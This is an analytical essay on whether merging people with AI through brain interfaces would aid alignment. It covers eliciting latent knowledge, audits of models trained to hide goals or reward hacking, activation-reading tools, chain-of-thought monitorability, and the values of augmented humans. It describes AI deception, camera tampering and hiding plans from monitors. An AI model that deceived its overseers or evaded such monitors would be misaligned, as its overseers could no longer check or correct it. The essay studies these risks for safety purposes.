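*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a faithful translator. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. It searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

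Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and then feed the camera a false picture of it. In both cases, the video would show the diamond on its pedestal.

The AI's prediction model must in some sense represent the theft, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Its makers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that its answers will be just as truthful in cases where people don't.

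Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the prediction model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If *z* is the prediction model's internal state and *v* is everything a person can see, the direct translator computes some function *f*(*z*) and the human simulator computes *g*(*v*). Their answers differ only when people would be fooled:

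| What happens in the vault | Can a person tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door turns the thief away | Yes | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A weak AI clumsily covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond, and the thief takes it | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A strong AI corrupts the camera's memory, using physics that nobody knows, and the thief takes the diamond | No | "Gone" | "Still there" |

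People can label only the kinds of case they understand, so the training data would include nothing like the last row. In the other rows, *f*(*z*) and *g*(*v*) are the same, so correct labels would not favour the direct translator over the simulator. Mistaken labels would favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 10 cases out of 1,000, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels by copying the mistakes, while the direct translator would match 990.

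Christiano and colleagues then consider ways to help people understand the vault better. A person could secretly plan the tampering and label the result, but a reporter could match those labels by simulating someone who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants could teach people new science, but training may discover useful patterns with much less effort than it takes to explain them. For instance, a network might predict how a protein folds long before anyone could build one that also explains why.

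Their next attempt is the closest to merging. People would adopt whatever model of the world best predicted the video, and so would think in something like the AI's terms. Even this could fail, because the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who had adopted it could predict every detail of the video and still not know how to use the model to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

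They think there is hope of solving the problem. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe. Finding familiar objects in the code might take a few years, but the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. They also think training could plausibly produce an honest reporter, since direct translation may be the most natural way to answer. They focus on the worst case because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people.

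Researchers have looked for training signals that would separate the two reporters. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator must give the same answer for both. A reporter that gives different answers must be using information the camera does not show, though not necessarily whether the diamond is safe.

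A neural link would also need a reporter, which would give its user impressions instead of answers. Suppose the link gives the businesswoman a sense of whether each of the AI's plans is honest, and its makers adjust it until her impressions match what she finds when she investigates. A link that gave her only the impression she would have formed by investigating the plan herself would pass this test. She would feel that she was seeing into the AI, but would learn nothing about the plans she could not investigate. More electrodes might make her impressions more vivid without telling her anything more about those plans.

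The businesswoman might not need to see the AI's goals. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions about the world, such as where the diamond is, and argue that honest answers to these may be enough for safety. If she knew that a plan would end with a witness being threatened, she could reject it without knowing why the AI had proposed it. She would still need a faithful translation to learn about the threat.

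### Concepts that people do not have

The vault example assumes that the AI can understand a question about a diamond. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that some of an AI's concepts may have no human equivalent. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of this factor. People may have no word or combination of words for what these have in common.

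English output would not rule this out. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", those words may not mean what a bank manager would mean by them.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate without a shared concept. One is to find a human idea that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than describing it, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will respond sensibly. The other is to learn the AI's concept. Someone could define "gloobish" as whatever the AI has picked out when its red light flashes, but they would then have a new word without understanding what it refers to.

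A neural link could easily give its user this kind of empty concept. She might have a distinctive feeling whenever the AI detected the factor that was shortening lives. The feeling would be reliable and seem to come from her own mind, but she would not know whether to respond with a vaccine or a new drainage system. She would still have to learn the concept from examples, as a medical student learns to read X-rays.

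The possibility of alien concepts matters for alignment because an instruction not to harm people relies on a concept of harm. Cappelen and Dever think that if an AI used a different concept, people could check whether facts about human flourishing determine how it applies. They describe their paper as exploratory and argue only that AI systems could have alien concepts, not that current systems do. In simple tasks, researchers can already describe some of a model's internal states in ordinary English. niplav expects AI systems' abstractions to become more alien as the systems surpass people, so this success may not last.

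### Insight within one head

People often do not know why they did something, even when the cause lies in their own brain. This weakens an argument that an advocate might make, that a link would need no translator because the parts of a brain understand one another without one.

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to pick matching cards, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. The shovel matched the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had not seen it. P.S. readily explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken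 shed.

P.S. lacked the connection that would have told him about the snow, but he did not notice that anything was missing. He produced a reason, and it seemed to him to be the real one. Although his case seems to support a faster link, a user whose link carried only part of what the AI was doing might fill the gaps just as confidently.

Later work has questioned whether such patients have two separate minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in their field of vision, by speaking or with either hand, but could not compare objects shown to different hemispheres. The researchers concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness, a conclusion Gazzaniga disputed. Either way, P.S. gave a false explanation of his own choice.

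People with intact brains do this too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, a failure known as choice blindness. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

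Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. In those cases, participants detected 80% of the switches. So people can gain some insight into their choices by examining them carefully, but they cannot judge how much insight they have by how sure they feel. A link that made the AI's decisions feel like the user's own would make the user feel sure of the reasons for them, whether or not it gave any insight into those reasons.

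Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, produced a similar effect in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the trial and also added a pattern representing bread to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. A device with write access might already be able to change what its user wants, and it might similarly make the user believe they had intended a choice the AI made.

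Lindsey also tested whether models could notice such patterns. In one trial, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and the model reported an unexpected thought about loudness or shouting. With the most effective strength and layer, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and identified the added concept only about 20% of the time. Even when they succeeded, they may have made up further details about the experience.

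Some researchers have found that models explain their own internal states better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to their architecture. A model already works with its own activations, while another model first has to learn how those activations correspond to its own. This suggests that a person joined to an AI would also have to learn such a correspondence, with a brain that represents things very differently from the AI.

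Even if a person could share the AI's view of itself, that view might be missing a lot. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models can report a small set of their internal representations and reason with them, while much more processing happens automatically. They compare this set to the small share of brain activity that people are aware of. A link to only the reportable part would give the user roughly what the AI could already have put into words.

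### Whether the AI contains a goal to read

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without representing any reason for doing so. An AI might similarly behave as if it had a goal even though no scan of its activations would find one. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for internal states that count as goals. To count, a state had to appear before the action, allow different means of carrying it out, and last while the action was under way.

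Researchers gave Qwen 253 programming tasks, each with two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contained a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) whose output represented the next step. From this output, they could get a plain English description of the step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the model began the step. When they copied the output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step there, so the output was affecting what the model did.

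This is good evidence that a device could read some of an AI's intentions before it acts. But the goals were small and all written in the prompt, so the researchers knew what to look for. The model also kept returning to the instructions, comparing them with the code it had written so far, and working out the goal again. It did not seem to store the goal and carry it forward. A goal picked up in training might not appear in any instructions and could be harder to find.

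When the researchers blocked those 122 heads from attending to the task, the model could still mostly write the next step. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The information evidently took other routes through the network too, so a monitor that watched only the best-known route might miss a goal.

Some misbehaviour may be easier to detect than the goals behind it. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting AI models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that there is a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score. Its researchers built probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, to pick up this signal in real time.

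### What auditors have found without a link

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an AI model's hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This is encouraging, but a brain link would not by itself give its user the training data.

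A larger test gave less support for reading a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models not to confess to a hidden behaviour. Each model had one of 14 such behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

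The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, in which the model might reveal what it hid in conversation. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easier models but did little for models trained on examples of the hidden behaviour. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%.

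Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the investigator still did not find the behaviour. It used these tools too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A person with a neural link could have the same trouble with a large amount of accurate information. But the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might have done better.

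Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe another's activations in words and a second model to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. AI investigators examining a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool.

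This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting models, warns that a system of this general kind might use the activations to work out what text the model had read, then infer a likely explanation from that text. Such a system would be very close to the human simulator in the vault. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce such invention. The method first produces a written description that people can inspect, and a separate model then answers questions from that description.

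For now, the most common way to follow an AI's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this text may reveal an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its final answers. But in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's interpretability team says one reason for concern is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team therefore considers it more urgent to read the model's activations directly.

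### Following the reasoning as it happens

niplav offers the best argument for a link here. A person with a brain interface might be able to follow an AI's thinking in real time and spot undesirable thoughts, including attempts to hide other thoughts. The businesswoman could then stop the AI when it first considered the witness, before it had built a whole strategy around the idea. People who read a transcript afterwards would be too late.

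The link could be useful without carrying much information. A detector like Goodfire's could monitor the AI's activations and give the user a feeling of unease when it found something wrong. That signal would need only one bit, and the user could then ask for details. This answers the objection about capacity, and it leaves the user to judge whether a plan is acceptable, which may be what people do best.

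The detector would have to be extremely accurate, however. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 small decisions a day and one of them serves a goal its user would reject. A detector that catches 99% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would probably catch the bad one, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms a day. The user would probably be ignoring its alarms within a week.

Researchers would also have to show that the translation remained accurate in cases no person could check. Lindsey's experiments suggest a partial test, in which researchers change something inside the AI and see whether the user's impression changes to match. This would catch a link that gave users only the impressions they would have formed anyway, but it would work only where researchers already knew what the change meant. Researchers would also need to find goals that no prompt contains. And they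 would need to make sure that an AI could not learn to hide its planning from the detector, since an AI with a reason to remove its human part would also have a reason to learn this.

If researchers solved these problems, the link could save valuable seconds. But most of the safety would come from the detector and the translator, and both could send their warnings to a screen.

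## Whether people made far more intelligent would keep good goals

Suppose engineers overcame all these difficulties and built an AI component that added ability but had no goals of its own. Everyone else would then share the world with an augmented human, a person who uses technology to think far more powerfully than anyone can today.

The merge would have moved the alignment problem from the machine to the person, because other people would be in much the same position as the makers of an advanced AI. They could not follow most of the augmented human's plans or verify the motives behind them, and might be unable to stop them.

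*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful. It proposes superhuman minds that closely resemble the human brain, including brains enhanced by implants, and claims that they would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it entirely if they came before artificial general intelligence. This is true only if augmented people would treat everyone else well, and even a decent person might not do so once augmented.

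### Selfishness with greater means

Most people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. Suppose a father wants his daughter to get into medical school. Today he can pay for a tutor. If he could outthink the people who set the exams and award the places, he could get her in without anyone noticing, and another applicant would lose a place. Power may also corrupt people, but he could do this even if he were no more selfish than before.

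In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that complete egoists are never aligned with one another, because each wants good things for themselves. People who favour their own family or community have a milder version of the same conflict. Carlsmith says evidence is still needed for the convenient hypothesis that augmented people would outgrow such preferences, or would soon have all they wanted for themselves and turn to helping others.

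### Values learned in a narrower world

A person's values can also fail because they developed in circumstances very different from the ones the person now faces. AI systems often have this problem. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs may do badly on nighttime ones, and someone who knows its weaknesses can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that people probably have the same weaknesses and called them human safety problems. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human being to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

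One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Would it be wrong to switch the game off? Would it be all right if the player saved it first but never meant to restart it? What if identical creatures were living in another copy of the game? Most people have no reliable intuitions about this. Leaving every copy running might also be wrong, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. An augmented human might face many such questions in a short time and have the power to act on the answers.

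Dai also worries that sincere attempts to help could go wrong. An AI that searches for whatever a person would like best may find something that exploits a flaw in that person's judgement, such as a new addiction or a very persuasive but wrong moral argument. An AI component with no goals of its own could still do this if its user told it to run such a search.

People have some protection against adopting bad goals, because reasoning and gut feeling can check each other. A man whose theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people may be too horrified to do it. But gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, and a merge could upset the balance between them and reasoning. If the AI component made the man's reasoning a thousand times more powerful and left his gut feelings unchanged, he might find an answer to every misgiving.

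niplav also mentions the danger of an ontological crisis, in which someone's picture of the world changes so much that it no longer contains the things their goals were about. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe futures in which uploaded people copy themselves in large numbers, or link their brains so closely that they stop being separate individuals. In such a future, someone who believes in "one person, one vote" would have to decide whether a man who has made a thousand copies of himself gets one vote or a thousand. The principle was not made for this case, and two people who had always agreed on it might extend it differently.

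An augmented human might also reason their way out of a value. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that some human values are discredited by how natural selection shaped them. For example, someone might argue that parents favour their own children only because ancestors who did so left more descendants, and conclude that the preference has no moral authority. Such arguments imply that human values should change drastically, and Dale and Saad think a complete approach to alignment must be able to handle them. If an augmented human accepted such an argument and gave up a value that others relied on, ordinary people would struggle to tell whether this was a moral discovery or a mistake.

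### Cyborg values

The engineer Kevin Warwick had surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm, although he had no medical need for it. He used the implant to sense distances by ultrasound, control a robotic hand across the Atlantic and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system.

Warwick worries less about physical additions to the body than about changes to the brain. In *Transhumanism* (2016), he argues that if a brain is part human and part machine, its moral decisions no longer have a purely human source. He asks whether such a person could keep traditional human morals, and whether they would come to regard ordinary humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees. He expects he would be happy to be enhanced, but people who stayed human might not be so happy about it. He raised the subject earlier in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003).

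Greater ability alone might weaken a person's sympathy for others. Suppose an augmented woman thinks a thousand times faster than her friends. A friend's five-second sentence would seem to her to last about 83 minutes. She might still wish her friends well, but she would probably spend much less time with them, and their concerns might gradually matter less to her. Warwick's experiments are not evidence that implants change anyone's morals, since his device was in his arm and he used it for simple signals.

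Competition could push values further from human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over more and more of their skills to non-conscious external modules, until the people themselves no longer experienced anything. If modules changed their users' values but also gave them a large advantage, those users could outcompete people who refused the modules.

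Helm-Burger's *A Path to Human Autonomy* also warns that some people would alter themselves to gain an advantage, despite the risk to their values, if technology allowed it. People keep most of the neurons they are born with, which limits how much they can change, but gene editing, brain interfaces and uploading could remove this limit. Helm-Burger rejects merging with AI because it implies a compromise over human values, but still wants some people to become digital minds, since otherwise humanity could not keep up. As safeguards, Helm-Burger proposes limits on how fast and how far people may modify themselves, and an "intelligence ladder" on which each level can understand those just above and below it.

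A ladder would make sudden changes easier to catch, but small ones could add up. If each step preserved 95% of what people at the level below cared about, they might find the people just above them reassuringly familiar. After ten steps, only about 60% of the original values would be left. People at the bottom could not check the top themselves and would have to rely on what people at the levels in between told them.

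### Small differences pursued to extremes

People who keep their values perfectly might still be a danger to one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, has argued that human value is fragile, in that a future lacking just one important ingredient could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for instance, people might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as to AI systems. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation. If Yudkowsky is right about value, these friends would be about as dangerous to him, if they had complete control of the future, as an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

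Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track for many stops, and a passenger going to one of those stops can take any of them. Then the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would both give a patient painkillers. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with blissful minds, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty.

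A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose Tom and Iris both value happiness and contact with reality, and the world has 100 units of resources to divide between these two goods. Iris thinks each is worthless without the other, so her score is happiness × contact. Tom adds them, with a slight preference for happiness, so his score is happiness + 0.9 × contact. They start from an even split, which is Iris's ideal and gives her a score of 2,500.

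| Tom's situation | Happiness | Contact with reality | Iris's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can move one unit | 51 | 49 | 2,499 |
| He controls everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| He controls everything, but each extra unit matters less to him | 55 | 45 | 2,475 |

While Tom can move only one unit, Iris would hardly notice that they disagree. Once he controls everything, she loses everything she values, although Tom's score rises only from 95 to 100. In the last row, Tom's score is √happiness + 0.9 × √contact, so he gets less out of each extra unit and splits his resources between the two. Iris then keeps 99% of her best score. Whether small differences become disastrous depends on how the value people get from each extra unit changes as they gain more, which nobody has measured at such extremes. Carlsmith adds that if values like Tom's in the last row would make powerful people safe, engineers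 might try to give them to AI systems too.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can count on people coming to agree if they think about their values for long enough. People can discover that a belief about bridges is false when their bridges fall down, but nothing similar may ever correct an unusual value. So two people who begin with slightly different values could think carefully for centuries and end up disagreeing more.

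Carlsmith explores this line of thought without fully endorsing it. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser, and that the frightening results depend on imagining a single agent with total control. One reader of the essay objects that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own, without seeming to make anyone worse off. This objection works while everyone has roughly similar power, but it is less reassuring if a few people are far more intelligent than the rest.

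### Whether more intelligent people behave better

Experiments offer some support for optimism about augmented people. In a study published in 2019, the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested participants' abstract reasoning and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner.

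At first, the two kinds of group cooperated about equally often. As people gained experience, cooperation rose in the higher-scoring groups until it was almost universal, and fell in the lower-scoring groups. Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008 when he combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, the college entrance test.

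When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. The higher scorers seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, so these results do not show that intelligent people are kinder.

For a selfish player, whether it pays depends on how much they need the other person. Let *R* be what each player earns per round when both cooperate, *T* what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, and *P* what each earns when both defect. If one defection makes the partner defect from then on, cooperating pays when

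*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

where *δ* is the chance of another round. With *T* = 50, *R* = 48 and *P* = 25, this comes to 0.08, so cooperation can pay even if the players will probably not meet again. Now suppose one player is augmented and can earn 47 per round without anybody's cooperation. For that player the figure rises to about 0.67. If the augmented player can earn more than 48 alone, no chance of future rounds is high enough, and only concern for the other person is left as a reason to cooperate.

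A later experiment by the same three economists, published in 2022, mixed higher and lower scorers in groups. The higher scorers used harsher strategies than they did among themselves, but the lower scorers still earned more than in groups of their own. If augmented people were like the higher scorers, ordinary people might gain from living alongside them and still be treated more harshly than augmented people treated one another.

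Extending these findings to augmented humans is risky. Everyone in these experiments was within the normal range of intelligence, and the rules gave every player the same power. People's test scores also reflect their schooling and upbringing, which may affect how they treat others, whereas an implant would add ability without that history. Intelligence also does not seem to make people much fairer when they judge an argument. Keith Stanovich and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side had very little to do with their intelligence.

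### Making people better as well as cleverer

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that enhancing people's intelligence without also improving their morals would put humanity in greater danger. Great harm is much easier to do than great good, and advances in science let smaller and smaller groups cause such harm. If enhancement sped up science and spread expertise, more people would be able to make weapons of mass destruction, and even a few who wanted to would be enough to cause great harm.

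Suppose 10,000 people can make such a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses one is about 1% a year. If ten million people can make one, the chance rises to over 99.99%, although no one's character has become worse.

Persson and Savulescu therefore called for research into moral enhancement, which would use biological methods to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that better problem solvers will find it easier to develop dangerous technologies, and suggest that combining cognitive and moral enhancement may be necessary.

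In response to the proposal, Elizabeth Fenton argued that moral enhancement would itself require great scientific progress, which more intelligent people could speed up, so holding back cognitive enhancement might delay moral enhancement too. John Harris objected that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom to choose what is right. He also thought that better reasoning was one of the main ways people become morally better. Persson and Savulescu answered that a morally enhanced person would be no less free than someone who is kind by nature.

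Whether intelligence alone would be enough depends partly on why intelligent people do dangerous things. niplav observes that most researchers making AI more capable are very intelligent, yet their work may put everyone at risk. They may lack some separate quality, such as wisdom, in which case niplav expects brain interfaces that raised only intelligence to bring no net benefit. But if people become cautious mainly by coming across the right arguments, enhanced researchers could consider more arguments more quickly, and more of them might change course.

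Adding moral enhancement to a merge would raise the alignment problem in another form, because somebody would have to choose the augmented person's values and check that they lasted. A device with enough access to the brain to make its user kinder could also make its user more loyal to the company that built it.

### Starting from a person

The best argument for augmenting people is that they would at least begin with human values. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "augmentation" as a way to obtain a superintelligence with good motives by taking someone whose motives are already acceptable and making that person more intelligent, rather than designing the motives. This might work for enhanced brains, uploaded brains or people with brain interfaces, but not for an AI built from scratch. Bostrom thinks the method looks better the less hope one has for the alternatives.

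He also sees serious risks. Human motivation, a complicated and poorly understood product of evolution, might not survive an enormous increase in intelligence. The enhancement might also alter it in subtle ways. An AI with a clean mathematical design could be easier to check, even if it were much stranger than any human.

That last point is weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2014. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learned most of their behaviour in training, and their makers cannot confidently rule out hidden goals. A fair comparison should recognise that nobody fully understands either the AI or the enhanced human mind.

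The person has some clear advantages over an AI. People have practised judging one another all their lives, and an adult's friends and colleagues can describe decades of behaviour. Most people also feel some sympathy for others without having been trained to pass a test of it. niplav thinks superintelligent human brains would be dangerous, but less so than superintelligent AI, and would trust an uploaded person in an unfamiliar situation more than an AI that only imitates people.

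An AI is much easier to experiment on than a person. Its developers can put the same model through thousands of situations, look at its activations and return to an earlier version if a change makes it worse, but no one can restore a living brain from a backup. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an uploaded person could try out changes on copies and discard the ones that failed, though being able to make deep changes to one's own mind would also bring new dangers.

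Several people who greatly fear AI want to make humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), see human enhancement as a possible way out because smarter people might be able to solve alignment. But enhancement would have to come in time, and one reader of *Biological superintelligence* doubts that good brain extensions will arrive before artificial general intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy recount Yudkowsky's comparison of enhancing humans to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is harder than working out how flight works and building a Boeing 747. A halt would give enhancement more time.

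Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires less of augmented people than Musk's does. The researchers would need to be clever enough to solve alignment, which no one has yet done, but they would not have to keep pace with a superintelligence or be trustworthy with unlimited power. If they were only somewhat more able than the best living scientists, they would still depend on other people, who could check much of their work. Musk's merge would have to make people far more able than that. They would then need others much less, and their human origins would be a much weaker guide to their behavior.

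## Who would be merged first

The danger that an augmented human's values pose to other people depends partly on who that human is. Today, doctors give brain implants to patients who are paralysed or have lost their speech. The first device that greatly raised its user's abilities would probably go to different people, whose money, employer, government and willingness to have surgery would matter more than their medical history.

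### Who has an implant now

Neuralink's first trial is open only to people aged 22 to 75 who have had little or no movement in their hands, wrists and arms for at least a year because of a spinal injury or ALS, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE (PRIME)*. They also need a stable caregiver and a life expectancy of at least a year. The trial excludes smokers, people with a psychiatric disorder and healthy volunteers. The company's VOICE study, according to Xogene, takes adults with severe speech impairment who also have limited use of their arms. According to Neuralink's *Restore independence through clinical trials*, participants pay nothing for the device or the operation, and no regulator has yet approved the company's implants for sale.

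Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then allowed a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but the company did not announce how many it would enroll.

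China has more recipients, spread over several companies. 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) counts about 120 people who had lived with an implant for over a month. The company StairMed accounted for 42 of them, and the Beinao-1 device had been implanted in more than 40 people. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) warns against comparing the national total with a single foreign firm's, and reports that the American company Synchron had given implants to ten people by November 2025.

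China also approved the first invasive brain interface for commercial use, in March 2026. The device, called NEO, rests on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* reports that it is only for people with spinal injuries who still have some use of their upper arms. By 5 December, surgeons had completed 14 commercial implantations, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*.

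Blind people have so far received implants mainly in the eye. Science Corp.'s PRIMA is a chip two millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina. The company tested it in 38 patients and put it on sale in Europe in July 2026. Neuralink had not implanted Blindsight in anyone by 3 December, though zhangguanghua expected the first operation before the end of the year.

Some of these patients could become the first merged people through a software update. Neuralink's Grok agent worked with an implant that Kenneth Shock already had, so existing users might get a more powerful AI without another operation. But anyone with a keyboard can also use an AI agent, so the update would give patients an advantage only if their implants could do something a keyboard could not. Current implants record from too little of the brain for a person and an AI to think together.

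### What would select the first powerful users

Patients have much more to gain from today's implants than healthy people do. Before his operation, Noland Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Vance points out that the first Neuralink implant would by definition be the worst the company ever made, but Arbaugh could expect far more from it than from the stick. A healthy programmer would run the same surgical risks for better control of a cursor. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among those risks.

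A device that made people much more intelligent would offer far more benefit for the risk. Even so, the first healthy volunteers would tend to be people who badly wanted an advantage or worried less than most about brain surgery. Merge Labs' plan to avoid electrodes might weaken this self-selection, but putting new proteins into healthy brain cells would still carry medical risks.

People who work for the maker would hear about the device early, understand it best and have the most faith in it. American regulators had stopped letting the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had founded an implant company, put his device in new patients. In 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed part of the hardware within months. Kennedy did this for research, and an insider who expected to become superhumanly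 intelligent would have a much stronger motive.

Money would matter more for healthy customers than it does in Neuralink's trials. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Neuralink had told investors it hoped to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, and assumed insurers would pay about $50,000 for each operation. 澎湃新闻 reports that a Shanghai insurance scheme already covers up to 30% of the cost of NEO. Insurers have less reason to pay for making a healthy person cleverer, so most customers would pay for it themselves. Many well-off families could find $50,000. The number of operations might be a harder limit. If a million people wanted 20,000 places, the company could charge far more or choose its customers.

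An army could avoid both the price and the shortage of volunteers. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, to develop two-way brain interfaces for able-bodied service members. It funded six teams the following year. The interfaces were meant to read from and write to 16 separate points within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in no more than 50 milliseconds. Suggested uses included controlling drones and defending computer networks. Sixteen points are far too few for a merge, but N3 is relevant because DARPA intended the technology for healthy people from the start.

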